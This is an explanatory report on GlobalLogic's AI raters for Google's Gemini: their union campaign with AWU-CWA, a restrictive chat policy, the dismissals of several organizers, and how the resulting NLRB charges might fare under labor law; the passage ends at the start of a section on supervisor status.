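# The GlobalLogic raters' organizing campaign, the Alphabet Workers Union and the labor board charges

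## The raters, their employers, the union and the law

GlobalLogic, a digital engineering company owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employs workers in the United States under a contract with Google. These workers, known in the industry as raters, score, check and rewrite the output of Google's AI products, including the chatbot Gemini. In late 2023, some of them began organizing with the Alphabet Workers Union-CWA (AWU-CWA), a part of the Communications Workers of America that is open to both employees and contractors of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In February 2025, GlobalLogic restricted its internal chat channels and fired Ricardo Levario, one of the most prominent organizers. AWU-CWA then took the case to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector workers' right to organize.

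### What a rater does

Google relied on raters to test and evaluate its search algorithms for years before it had a chatbot. Raters began to receive AI tasks around January 2023, according to *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), which draws on interviews with raters at other Google suppliers, including Appen, and on their written instructions. Google later renamed the Bard chatbot Gemini.

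One example in those instructions uses the prompt "Who is Michael Jackson?" The model's answer gave 1983 as the release year of the film *Moonwalker*, which came out in 1988. Raters were to treat the mistake as minor because the date matters little to the question. In other tasks, raters compared two answers. An Appen rater, for example, had to rate two accounts of the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care for helpfulness and relevance. The guidelines for helpfulness had six points, including specificity, freshness and coherence. Raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, but did not have to do a rigorous fact check. Some deadlines were as short as three minutes. Google gave contractors who compared Gemini's answers with those of Anthropic's Claude up to 30 minutes a prompt, according to internal documents that The Decoder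 describes.

Raters at GlobalLogic did more than scoring. Levario often graded and rewrote the model's answers, or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products, according to Fraizer (2025) in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, an article in The Nation. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, helped teach the AI to filter out hateful and violent material, including child sexual abuse material.

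Raters could at first skip a prompt that they lacked the expertise to judge, such as one on coding or mathematics. In December 2024 Google withdrew that option for GlobalLogic's raters, according to internal guidance reported in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. They then had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. The reply does not address the answers that raters rewrite and the instructions they draft, which, according to Levario, were used in training.

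### From Google to the staffing agencies

GlobalLogic had long supplied Google with "generalist raters" for search. The AI program began in spring 2023 with a new group, the "super raters", who usually held a master's degree or a doctorate. Levario had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade when a LinkedIn recruiter looking for teachers contacted him. He started on May 1, 2023, as one of the first 25 super raters. By summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week. Fraizer writes that when this wasn't enough, the company turned to staffing agencies for more.

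An agency rater therefore works for a staffing firm, on a team run by GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose client is Google. Google denies being the raters' employer. "These individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet," it told reporters in 2025. AWU-CWA has argued in other cases that Google is a joint employer, a company with enough control over another firm's workers to share legal responsibility for them. GlobalLogic is one of several suppliers. Shannon Wait, an AWU-CWA organizer, estimates that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, but Google publishes no count.

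A rater's benefits depend on the type of contract. According to the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, the raters' demand letter from spring 2025, full-time employees received sick leave, vacation and holiday pay. Temporary workers whom GlobalLogic hired directly received only sick leave, and agency raters received none of the three unless local law required them. Levario spent his first year as a temporary worker.

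According to the letter, everyone with holiday pay also had sick leave. But in the survey it cites as support, which employees ran themselves, about 35 percent of respondents reported holiday pay and only 15 percent reported sick leave. These percentages are a rough guide at best. Some respondents may have misunderstood their entitlements, or the rules may have varied more than the letter suggests.

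### Pay and headcounts

The published pay figures come from workers and their union, or from journalists who interviewed workers. GlobalLogic declined to comment for Fraizer's article. Wired magazine's figures for super raters on GlobalLogic's own payroll look much higher than the others. Outlook Business repeats Wired's figures in *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

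| Source | Group | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Workers Union | Generalist raters without a promotion | $16.00 to $19.57, average $17.47 |
| Alphabet Workers Union | Super raters | $20 to $30, average $21.85 |
| Alphabet Workers Union | Some super raters hired in 2023, starting pay | $28 to $32 |
| Fraizer | Generalist raters | from $16 |
| Fraizer | Super raters | $20 or more |
| Wired | Super raters employed directly | $28 to $32 |
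| Wired | Super raters employed through agencies | $18 to $22 |

Most of the gap is explained by when GlobalLogic hired people and whether it hired them directly or through an agency. Wired's range for direct employees, $28 to $32, matches the letter's starting pay for some of the 2023 hires. Few super raters can still have earned that much by the time of the survey. With a minimum of $20 and an average of $21.85, fewer than one respondent in four could have made $28 or more. Fraizer reports that agency raters took home about two-thirds of their coworkers' wages after the agencies' cut. Two-thirds of $28 to $32 is roughly $19 to $21, which is within Wired's range for agency raters.

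The lowest agency wage Wired reported is $2 below the survey's minimum for super raters, so the survey may have missed some of the worst-paid people. The survey's maximum of $30 is also below the $32 at which some started, according to the letter.

The headcounts measure different things too. Wired's figure of up to 2,000 covers super raters hired over the life of the program. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) attributes to the union a figure of about 1,800, which covers everyone at work around February 2025, including generalists. By May 2025, Fraizer put the number at about 1,400. Hundreds of layoffs in early 2025, perhaps with some resignations, would account for the drop. The raters' letter still used the 1,800 figure that spring, when it was probably out of date.

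### A union without an election

Most American unions come to represent a workplace by winning a majority vote run by the NLRB or by persuading the employer to recognize them. The employer must then bargain with the union over a contract for the whole group of workers. AWU-CWA admits members without waiting for a vote or recognition. Any Alphabet employee, temp or contractor in the United States or Canada can join. In January 2024 the union counted over 1,400 members across Alphabet.

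At GlobalLogic, AWU-CWA can recruit, run surveys, organize petitions, talk to the press and file charges with the NLRB. It cannot make GlobalLogic negotiate, and it has no contract there to set wages or require a good reason for firing someone. Members who want bargaining or a contract first need to win a union election or gain recognition from their employer. Contract workers at YouTube Music won a union election 41 to 0, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *our wins*, but Alphabet refused to bargain, saying they were not its employees.

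AWU-CWA's earlier campaigns among Google's raters show what it could win without bargaining rights. The first was at RaterLabs, a subsidiary of the Australian company Appen whose only known client was Google. Some raters there earned as little as $10 an hour, although Google's standards for contractors, announced in 2019, set a minimum of $15. In May 2022 RaterLabs raters began a petition to Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive in charge of search, and in October they met RaterLabs management. Appen announced raises in December, and from January 1, 2023, raters earned $14 or $14.50 an hour, depending on experience. *In Response to Worker Demands*, a statement from CODE-CWA, the parent union's tech-organizing campaign, calls these the first raises in RaterLabs' history and estimates that they reached 3,000 to 5,000 people.

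Appen and Google did not answer when Computer Weekly asked them about the raises, so the union's claim of credit rests on the timing, which is fairly persuasive. One RaterLabs worker said she had gone eight years without a raise before getting one within about two months of the meeting. The new rates were still below Google's minimum, and on February 1, 2023, dozens of raters delivered another petition at its headquarters. Alba (2023), in *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*, reported more pay for contractors that month, but in June the union still said Appen's raters made less than $15.

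The second campaign began when Appen dismissed the rater Ed Stackhouse and five colleagues on May 31, 2023. Earlier that month Stackhouse had written to Congress that the pace of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Appen cited "business conditions", although the six had just received emails offering bonuses for longer hours. On June 14 AWU-CWA went to the NLRB and accused Appen and Google, as joint employers, of retaliation. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023) reports that nine days later Appen told the six they would return to work with back pay.

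Appen gave in before the NLRB ruled, so the case set no precedent on retaliation or on Google's status. The jobs also depended on a contract that Google could end. In January 2024 Alphabet told Appen that it would terminate all their contracts from March 19. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) says the decision affected at least 2,000 workers. The statement does not accuse Google of canceling because of the organizing. But raters at any supplier face the same risk, because a win against their direct employer does not oblige the client to keep the contract.

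### The right to discuss pay

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together, or on each other's behalf, over pay and working conditions. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. The protection applies to most private-sector employees, with or without a union, but not to supervisors or independent contractors.

The NLRB's *Your Right to Discuss Wages* explains that employees may discuss pay with coworkers, unions, the press and the public. They may do so during working time if the employer allows other non-work conversation. An employer may not forbid these discussions, require permission for them or punish people for them, and a policy that merely discourages them can also be unlawful. Rules against unauthorized use of the employer's equipment are sometimes lawful and sometimes not. Both the right to discuss pay and these equipment rules can apply to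 a company chat channel.

*Stericycle*, a 2023 Board decision, sets the test for workplace rules that do not mention wages or unions. The Board presumes such a rule unlawful if an employee could reasonably read it as limiting protected activity, unless the employer shows that a narrower rule would not serve its legitimate purpose. According to SHRM, the human resources association, *Stericycle* was still in force in August 2026, but the NLRB's chief prosecutor, General Counsel Crystal Carey, was asking the Board to overturn it. An outright ban on discussing wages is a plainer violation, and in February 2026 Carey told regional offices to concentrate on violations of that kind in cases about employer policies.

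### From a charge to a court

A case starts when a worker or a union files a charge, an accusation of unlawful conduct, with one of the NLRB's regional offices. Agents there gather evidence and may take sworn statements, and the regional director decides whether the charge has merit. According to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*, this typically takes 7 to 14 weeks, though some cases take much longer. If the director dismisses the charge, whoever filed it has two weeks to appeal to the General Counsel's office in Washington, and no court can review the result.

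If the charge has merit, the agency first tries to settle. It issues a complaint, the formal case against the employer, only if that fails. Newspapers often call the original charge a "complaint", as the headline of Eidelson's article on GlobalLogic does, and this can make an untested accusation sound like a government finding. More than half of all charges are withdrawn or dismissed, according to the NLRB's *Unfair Labor Practice Charges Filed Each Year*, and most charges with merit are settled.

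After a complaint, NLRB lawyers present the case to an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the Board itself, a panel of presidential appointees, and from there to a federal court of appeals. Even a case that settles without a trial can take more than a year. AWU-CWA filed a charge in December 2021 for Tuesday Carne, a Google data center worker fired after she raised concerns about holiday pay, and the NLRB announced a settlement with back pay in July 2023.

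To undo the harm of a violation, the NLRB can order an employer to reinstate a fired worker with back pay, change an unlawful policy and post a notice promising to obey the law. It cannot impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable. In *Thryv*, a 2022 decision, the Board added compensation for other financial losses that result from a firing. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether it had that power, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to settle the question, according to HR Law Watch. For a large company, the direct cost of losing a case like Levario's is therefore small, roughly the wages it would have paid anyway minus what the worker earned elsewhere.

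The Board also had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025, after President Trump fired one member, Gwynne Wilcox, that January. Regional offices could still investigate, but an employer that appealed a judge's ruling could expect to wait for a decision. The Board regained its quorum on January 7, 2026, and since August it has had a 3-1 Republican majority, according to the law firm Troutman's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026).

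The regional offices had also fallen behind. In March 2026 they had about 17,000 open investigations, almost 10,000 of them more than six months old, according to an agency official in Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Has 17,000 Open Unfair Labor Cases, Operations Chief Says* (2026). New charges now go on a waiting list until an investigator is free, and filers must submit initial evidence within two weeks. Carey said that by late August the regions had completed 9,247 of the investigations pending when she took office in January and had cut the number of cases awaiting a decision on merit by more than half.

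## Organizing, limits on workplace chat and the firings, late 2023 to May 2025

The raters began organizing outside the company's systems. About 80 raters were in a WhatsApp group at the end of 2023, according to Wired, and some of them approached AWU-CWA early the next year. Union organizer Shannon Wait told Fraizer that GlobalLogic raters first contacted her in February 2024.

Raters could join AWU-CWA immediately, but few did. The union had 18 members at GlobalLogic in December 2024, about 1 percent of the roughly 1,800 raters working that winter. Fear was probably one reason. Rachael Sawyer, who started in spring 2024, described a "culture of fear" in which people learned they had lost their jobs when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning. She said the natural response was to freeze and accept conditions as they were.

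### The grievances

Raters' pay for much the same work depended on their degrees, their hiring dates and whether they worked through an agency. In an Alphabet Workers Union survey published with the raters' demand letter in April 2025, 70 percent of respondents said they got no raise when GlobalLogic promoted them, and another 2 percent called their raise minimal. According to the letter, some raters turned down jobs as reviewers or team leads because the extra work brought no extra pay.

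The winter holidays made the gap in benefits more visible, because raters without holiday pay lost six days' wages in six weeks over Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year. The organizers made their big push for members in January, just after those smaller paychecks, and the timing may have helped them.

Raters also complained about time pressure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, quotes a fact-checker employed by Digitive, one of at least seven staffing firms that supplied workers to GlobalLogic. She had five minutes for each task, and managers closely tracked her times. "I feel like a factory worker for knowledge," she said. Another Digitive worker called the estimated task times "the almighty driver" of the job, especially during layoffs, and said raters often couldn't get clear instructions until they were halfway through a task. A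 third recalled the man in charge of Google's rating projects warning, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job."

Managers expected accuracy as well as speed. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to be right 97 percent of the time after almost no training, with written guidance that did not cover many of the answers they saw. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater and AWU-CWA member, said raters who did not know something were told to ask Gemini instead of researching it themselves. If so, the time limits were also a problem for Google, because raters were using one AI answer to check another.

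Some raters' tasks also included disturbing violent or sexual material. These raters received a form acknowledging this, which, according to the demand letter, implicitly threatened their jobs. A rater at Cynet, another of the staffing firms, said signing was mandatory. Sawyer refused to sign and kept her job, so GlobalLogic and its agencies do not seem to have enforced the requirement consistently.

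These are workers' accounts, which the union helped collect. Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited 160 data workers from many companies through social media and worker networks, and interviewed 15 of them. That method can show what some GlobalLogic raters experienced, but not how many had five-minute timers.

### The January survey

Wired reports that a worker leaving GlobalLogic in January 2025 called on colleagues to organize. Levario told Eidelson that management deleted posts about working conditions from the company's internal social channels. Wired also reports that threads were deleted.

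The channels mattered because so many raters worked from home. GlobalLogic had long encouraged remote staff to use them to get to know each other. "The social spaces helped us to feel less robotic and more human," the rater Faith Frontera said in a comment HR Grapevine (2025) quotes from Wired. The channels also gave organizers a practical way to reach people on different teams and different agencies' payrolls.

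On January 21 Levario and other union members used the channels to send all 1,800 of their coworkers a survey on pay, benefits and working conditions. The figures in the April letter, which also covered the whole workforce, probably come from this survey. The letter does not give the number of responses. Its percentages for paid time off, holiday pay and sick leave are all consistent with a sample of 126 people, or 7 percent of the workforce, but also with some larger samples. If the number was near 126, the survey was a weak basis for estimating average pay. It could still work well as an organizing tool, because it gave raters a reason to compare their wages.

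Wired reports that membership grew from 18 to 60 after the survey. Fraizer writes that it tripled after GlobalLogic fired Levario in February. The two accounts may well describe the same growth, since the survey and the firing were less than three weeks apart and 60 is slightly more than triple 18. Neither gives a count for the day of the firing, so it is impossible to tell how many people joined because of the survey and how many because of the firing.

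Some later summaries of Wired's reporting get the year wrong. Outlook Business reports that membership reached about 60 by early 2024, when raters were only starting to work with the union. It also dates a July 2025 return-to-office order to July 2024. Fraizer's and Eidelson's dates are safer to use because both wrote in the first half of 2025, within months of the events.

Even at 60 members, the union had signed up only about 3 percent of the raters. A union needs signatures from 30 percent of the workers it wants to represent to petition the NLRB for an election. At GlobalLogic, that would have been about 540 people if the group had included every rater. The campaign was still small when the company changed its chat rules.

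### The social channels policy

GlobalLogic announced the new rules in early February, about two weeks after the survey. Published accounts differ on what the rules prohibited. Fraizer and Wired report a ban on all use of the social channels during working hours. According to Eidelson, the union's NLRB charge accused GlobalLogic of prohibiting discussion of wages in the channels while allowing other non-work topics. A CODE-CWA (2025) newsletter published the same week as the charge mentions only restrictions on discussing working conditions. None of these accounts quotes the policy.

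The difference matters for the legal case, because an employer that allows other non-work conversation generally has to allow talk about pay as well.

A recording of a staff meeting is the best evidence of how GlobalLogic presented the rules to raters. AWU-CWA shared audio with Eidelson, and The Nation reviewed a recording for Fraizer's article. Both journalists quote almost the same words from an unnamed manager. She encouraged raters to keep chatting about movies, books, food and pets, and to share memes and jokes. She said that talk about "money and days off" and benefits was not "work-appropriate to share with everyone" and belonged in one-on-one conversations. She also warned against "negativity" and "things that could stir the pot and upset people".

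Her remarks are hard to reconcile with a complete ban during working hours. She said the jokes help "you get through the workday", which suggests that she expected people to share them at work. This fits the union's description better than Fraizer's, but both could be partly right. GlobalLogic may have announced a general ban but let managers tolerate small talk, or it may have had separate rules about when raters could use the channels and what they could discuss there. Only the policy's text could settle what the company formally decided, because the recording shows what one manager told her staff.

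Whatever its exact terms, the policy made organizing harder. Fraizer writes that it stopped most organizing conversations, and Frontera said losing the channels took away her sense of community. Membership could still grow because the union did not depend entirely on GlobalLogic's systems. The first group had formed on WhatsApp, and by the spring there was also a private chat for union members.

### The firing of Ricardo Levario

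Levario was by then a task lead on a team of super raters. According to Wired, he had already received a warning when he took his concerns above GlobalLogic's management. The day after the recorded meeting, he filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job.

Fraizer reports those times but not the date, which can be worked out from other accounts. Eidelson, writing on Tuesday, February 18, reports that Levario learned of his firing "last week", so the Monday was February 10. Wired puts the complaint four days before the dismissal, on Thursday, February 6. The meeting would then have been on February 5, within a day or so of the new policy.

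Levario said that GlobalLogic told him he was being fired for violating the policy, and his account is the only source given for that reason. Outlook Business puts it in quotation marks, as "violating social spaces policy", but attributes it to him, and neither Fraizer nor Eidelson cites a dismissal letter.

If his account is correct, he sent the survey about two weeks before the policy existed, so the survey could not have broken it. Any violation must then have come in the six days or so between the announcement and his dismissal. HR Grapevine writes that GlobalLogic fired him after he continued to use the forums, which would fit that timing, but it does not describe a particular post.

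According to the union, GlobalLogic created the policy because Levario had raised the subject of pay, then fired him under it. The two sides may therefore agree on much of what he did and disagree mainly about whether the company could lawfully punish him for it. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment for Eidelson's article and declined to comment for Fraizer's.

The role of the whistleblower complaint is less clear. Levario sent it to Hitachi, but the reply came from GlobalLogic, the company whose conduct had troubled him, so someone there knew about the complaint before he lost his job. Four hours is a short time to consider a complaint and decide to fire the person who made it, so GlobalLogic may have decided earlier, perhaps over the weekend. The reason could have been the complaint or his activity in the channels. Fraizer does not describe what Levario wrote to Hitachi. The exact times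 in the article seem to come from emails or calendar entries, but the article cites no document for them.

AWU-CWA filed its charge on February 18, eight days after the firing. The NLRB's public case page, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), lists allegations of retaliation for concerted activity and of coercive rules.

### Michael Bailey

Michael Bailey, another super rater, got into trouble after GlobalLogic's layoffs in early 2025. When his team learned that its workload would increase, he said he wished his laid-off colleagues were still there to share it. In an exchange that The Nation obtained, a leader told him that "no one is restricting your right to speak about the conditions" but that there was a time and place for it, and compared his remark to talking about malt liquor and a dance contest in church.

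GlobalLogic later called Bailey to a disciplinary meeting, which he recorded with consent. According to Fraizer, the leader told Bailey that his efforts to "rally the troops" were having a negative effect and that he had to choose "whether to comply or to keep doing what you're doing". If he carried on, the leader said, "we can't be surprised with how things play out afterwards".

This is stronger evidence of the company's motive than anything published about Levario's firing. In the passages Fraizer quotes, the leader objects to Bailey's influence on his coworkers and gives a fairly plain warning about what might follow. The leader does not criticize the quality of Bailey's ratings or accuse him of misusing a chat channel. A fuller transcript might add other complaints about him, but it could not easily give the quoted remarks an innocent meaning.

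The evidence for what came next is weaker because Fraizer does not cite a document for it. According to Fraizer, Bailey shared the audio in the private chat for union members, a company leader got into the chat and saw the recording, and GlobalLogic fired Bailey. Fraizer does not give a date or the reason the company gave Bailey. GlobalLogic may have fired him for the organizing it had warned him about, for sharing a recording of a disciplinary meeting, or for both. It is also unclear whether the chat was on a company system, which managers could normally access, or on a private app that the leader had to join under false pretenses.

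### The third firing

After the first two firings, GlobalLogic tightened its limits on conversation further. Content moderators could no longer ask each other too many questions, Fraizer reports, even though they still had to meet the 97 percent accuracy target. The rule would have made organizing harder, but the article doesn't show whether that was its purpose.

GlobalLogic also planned to have low-level leaders oversee performance reviews. One worker told her colleagues that these duties might affect whether they could join the union, and the company fired her.

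She had reason to be concerned. Federal labor law does not protect supervisors' right to organize, and an employee can count as a supervisor if they use independent judgment to discipline or reward other employees, or effectively recommend such decisions. Overseeing reviews would not automatically make a team lead a supervisor, since that would depend on how much authority came with the task and whether the reviews affected people's pay or jobs. But the change could have given GlobalLogic an argument for excluding some of the campaign's most experienced organizers, such as Levario, who had held lead roles.

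This firing has the least published evidence of the three. Fraizer does not name the worker, quote her warning or give the company's reason for dismissing her, and cites no recording or document. The company had fired her by late May 2025, when the article appeared. By then, according to Fraizer, Levario and Bailey had taken their cases to the NLRB, and the worker planned to do the same.

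## The charges filed with the National Labor Relations Board

Three charges against GlobalLogic appear in the NLRB's public records. AWU-CWA filed two with the agency's Oakland office, in February and May 2025, and an individual filed the third with the Tampa office that December. The NLRB lists charges before it investigates them.

| Case number | Date | Charging party | Employer named | Allegations |
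|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-CA-360463 | February 18, 2025, amended May 30, 2025 | AWU-CWA (CWA Local 9009) | GlobalLogic and Hitachi, as joint employers | Coercive rules; retaliation for concerted activity (both Section 8(a)(1)) |
| 32-CA-366940 | May 30, 2025 | AWU-CWA (CWA Local 9009) | GlobalLogic and Hitachi, as joint employers | Discharge (Section 8(a)(3)) |
| 12-CA-377026 | December 12, 2025 | An individual | "Global Logic Inc." | Coercive rules; retaliation for concerted activity (both Section 8(a)(1)) |

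Section 8(a)(1) of the National Labor Relations Act bars employers from interfering with protected concerted activity. Section 8(a)(3) bars employers from discriminating against employees to discourage union membership, so the case depends on whether union activity was a reason for the firing.

### Who is in the dockets

The February charge is about the chat policy and Levario's firing. The union wrote that the firing "resulted in a chill" on his coworkers' willingness to use their rights, Eidelson reported.

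It is less clear which workers and actions the May charge covers. The NLRB's case page names no worker, and the agency's category for the allegation includes layoffs and refusals to hire as well as firings. HR Grapevine reported in September 2025 that two workers besides Levario had gone to the NLRB over their dismissals, but the union is the charging party in both Oakland cases. Because a union can file on a worker's behalf and one charge can cover several people, the two workers' dismissals could be part of the May charge, the amendment to the February charge, or both. The NLRB releases the text of the charges only on request.

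The NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025) page for the Florida case spells the company's name differently but lists the same Santa Clara address and the same New York law firm as the union's cases. It does not give the person's job, and GlobalLogic employs many people who are not raters, so the charge may be unrelated to the campaign.

The National Labor Relations Act generally allows six months to file a charge, so given the filing date, the alleged retaliation probably happened after mid-June 2025, too late to be one of the three firings that Fraizer describes. The alleged rule could be older, because an employer continues to break the law for as long as it keeps an unlawful rule in force. The rule could be the February chat policy or something else.

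None of the charges names Google. AWU-CWA's first charge, in 2021, named Google, Alphabet and the staffing company Adecco as joint employers in a dispute at a data center contractor (Hoff, 2021, *New Google Union Argues Tech Giant Jointly Liable for Labor Law Violations*). Leaving Google out of the GlobalLogic cases makes them simpler, because the union doesn't have to prove that Google had control over the chat rules or the firings, but it also means that an order would not bind Google. In April 2026 the Board ruled that Google was a joint employer of staff at another contractor, Accenture, and ordered it to bargain with AWU-CWA (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*). That ruling does not cover GlobalLogic's raters.

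To get an order against Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, the union must prove Hitachi's control, because ownership is not enough. Google's claim that the raters are Hitachi's employees supports the union on this point, but Google has an interest in placing responsibility on another company.

### Is the chat policy a coercive rule?

The answer depends heavily on whether the policy banned all use of the social channels during working hours or banned discussing pay while allowing other small talk. Published accounts differ on this.

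An explicit ban on discussing wages plainly violates the law, so the *Stericycle* test matters only if the policy was less explicit. In that case, the law firm Benesch explains, the General Counsel must show that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights before the employer has to justify it.

Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, told regional offices to keep applying existing precedent, including *Stericycle*, which she is challenging in a case against Honeywell. The Board's Republican majority overturned its first precedent on September 23, in a decision about discipline for workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. News outlets had reported no reversal of *Stericycle* by early December.

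A reversal would probably help GlobalLogic only if its policy was neutral. Carey presumably wants to bring back the test from *Boeing*, a 2017 decision that gave employers' reasons more weight. But *Boeing* listed a ban on discussing wages or benefits with coworkers as an example of a rule that the Board would always find unlawful. In August 2026, the current Board also found a Smoothie King franchise's rule against discussing pay unlawful, according to a weekly summary from the NLRB (2026). That was a default judgment, so it is weak evidence of how the Board would rule in a contested case.

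GlobalLogic has not argued its case in public, but a neutral ban on chat would give it a respectable defense. It could say that it pays raters to rate and that chat distracts them, whatever the subject. Employers have a limited right to restrict protected activity on company time and property, as the D.C. Circuit acknowledged in *Vermont Information Processing, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026). The Board applied similar reasoning to email systems in its 2019 decision in *Caesars Entertainment*. On October 28, 2026, it upheld a Tesla rule on the use of company technology at a New York plant where employees were organizing. Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports that the Board relied on a 2019 ruling. That ruling was probably *Caesars Entertainment*.

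Even a neutral ban could be found unlawful. Since its 1983 *Our Way* decision, the Board has distinguished between "working time", when employees are supposed to be working, and "working hours", which can include their breaks. A ban that covers breaks is much harder to justify. Fraizer and Wired both describe this ban as applying during working hours, though that may just be the journalists' wording.

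*Caesars* also has an exception for workplaces where the employer's system is the only reasonable way for employees to reach each other. The union could try to invoke this exception because raters worked from home for several different employers. GlobalLogic would respond that raters had a WhatsApp group and a private union chat. Some raters could therefore talk outside the company's system, but an organizer would have needed contact details to reach the other 1,700.

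The policy's timing is probably a bigger problem for GlobalLogic. Under *Lutheran Heritage*, a 2004 decision, a rule that an employer adopts in response to union activity is unlawful even if its wording is neutral. AWU-CWA says GlobalLogic wrote the policy because Levario had raised the subject of pay, and the company announced it about two weeks after his survey. To rebut this, GlobalLogic would need evidence of another reason, such as earlier complaints about time lost to chat.

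If the policy singled out pay, the argument about distraction mostly fails, because a conversation about movies takes up as much working time as one about holiday pay. The recording of the staff meeting suggests that the policy did single out pay. GlobalLogic could reply that the policy targeted "negativity", the manager's other theme, and that pay was only her example. That wouldn't help much under *Stericycle*. SHRM gives a broad rule against negative comments about the company as an example of one that could fail the test, because employees may take it to cover complaints about pay. GlobalLogic could also say that the manager misdescribed a neutral policy, but it would then have to explain why raters should have trusted the text over their manager.

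Carey's enforcement priorities give GlobalLogic little protection. In February 2026 she told regional offices to police workplace rules less strictly after finding cases with no evidence that the employer had enforced the rule or that the rule had harmed anyone, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Legal Chief Calls for Lighter Policing of Workplace Rules* (2026). Levario says GlobalLogic enforced its policy by firing him.

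### Motive, and the Vermont salary spreadsheet

When an employer says it had a lawful reason for a firing, the Board applies the test from its 1980 decision *Wright Line*. The General Counsel must show that protected activity was a motivating factor in the firing. The employer then has to prove that it would have fired the person anyway, and finding a good reason in the file afterwards isn't enough.

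The Vermont case shows how this works in circumstances fairly similar to Levario's. In February 2022 Christopher Bendel, an engineer at the software company Vermont Information Processing (VIP), compared salaries with a colleague on the company's Google Workspace. He then made a spreadsheet, and about 25 coworkers added their pay. VIP's management fired him within 70 minutes of discovering it. The next day they read the chat messages of the three colleagues who had helped him start the spreadsheet, and fired them too.

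VIP conceded that the spreadsheet was a factor in Bendel's firing, so the dispute was about whether he would have lost his job without it. The company said he had used the spreadsheet to disrupt a restructuring. The D.C. Circuit said an employer cannot fire someone for protected activity just because it dislikes how or why the person did it. VIP also accused him of misusing its technology, but the executives who chose to fire him had not mentioned this at the time, and the company had no record of disciplining anyone else for it. The court was not persuaded that VIP would have fired him for his supposed hostility either, since the company had been planning a new role for him before the spreadsheet appeared.

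On May 26, 2026, more than four years after Bendel's firing, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Board's finding on him. Its order requires VIP to offer him his job back and pay him for his losses.

The NLRB's complaint accused VIP of firing his three colleagues for creating and sharing the spreadsheet, but the Board later ruled that VIP had fired them for their chats, including chats about "workplace conditions" in general. The court vacated the findings on the three colleagues and sent their cases back because VIP had no warning that it needed to defend itself on that point. The court did not rule that the firings were lawful.

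GlobalLogic is in a stronger position than VIP in some ways. It had a technology policy and, by Levario's account, cited it when it fired him, so it would not be inventing a rule afterward. The timing is also less damning than VIP's 70 minutes, since GlobalLogic fired Levario almost three weeks after he sent the survey. The company could also present his earlier warning as part of an ordinary disciplinary history. But if he was speaking for other raters when he went above management, GlobalLogic may have been punishing protected activity when it warned him.

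GlobalLogic can defend itself by saying Levario broke a rule only if the rule was lawful. If he broke it by posting about pay, and GlobalLogic had no right to stop him, the company comes close to admitting that it broke the law when it gives that reason. Even if the rule was lawful and neutral, GlobalLogic would still need to identify something he did after the announcement and show that it treated other people's chatter the same way. That would be difficult because a manager had encouraged raters to share memes.

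His whistleblower complaint to Hitachi complicates the question of motive. If GlobalLogic fired him for the complaint, the NLRB would need to know what he wrote. The Act would probably protect a complaint about raters' shared working conditions, but not a purely personal grievance, which another law might cover.

The recorded warning makes GlobalLogic's motive easier to show in Michael Bailey's case. The company could argue that his remark about missing his laid-off colleagues was a personal complaint and therefore not concerted activity. Carey might be receptive to that argument in principle, since she wants the Board to revisit *Miller Plastic Products*, a 2023 decision on what counts as concerted activity. But the leader evidently thought Bailey was influencing other people. A better defense would be that the company fired him for sharing the recording of his disciplinary meeting, if it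 had a lawful rule against this and had applied it to others.

The case of the worker who warned colleagues about their eligibility to join the union has the most direct link to union activity, which Section 8(a)(3) bars employers from punishing. The NLRB would still need proof that the company knew about her warning and fired her because of it.

Recent decisions do not suggest the Board will automatically favor either side. In late May 2026 it found that Nitro Construction Services had unlawfully laid off two employees over protected activities (NLRB, 2026). A few days later it ruled against a dental practice, Aqua Dental, and the chairman relied on the employer's shifting explanations as evidence of motive (NLRB, 2026). The same week it unanimously cleared Starbucks over two firings in Portland. In March its Republican members reversed a judge and sided with a New York hospital, finding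 that it would have fired a radiology technician regardless of her role in an organizing drive, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Labor Board Backs Hospital Firing Despite Protected Activity* (2026).

The Vermont ruling would matter if the GlobalLogic cases reached an appeal, because an employer anywhere in the country can challenge a Board order in the D.C. Circuit. It doesn't guarantee the raters a win, since the court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the Board's finding and might defer equally to a Board that read similar facts in the employer's favor. The ruling also gives NLRB lawyers a reason to draft any complaint carefully. If the complaint mentions only Levario's pay survey, the Board could not safely decide later that GlobalLogic had fired him for complaining to Hitachi.

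### Was Levario a supervisor?

Levario was a task lead, so GlobalLogic could argue that he was a supervisor and that the law did not protect him at all.

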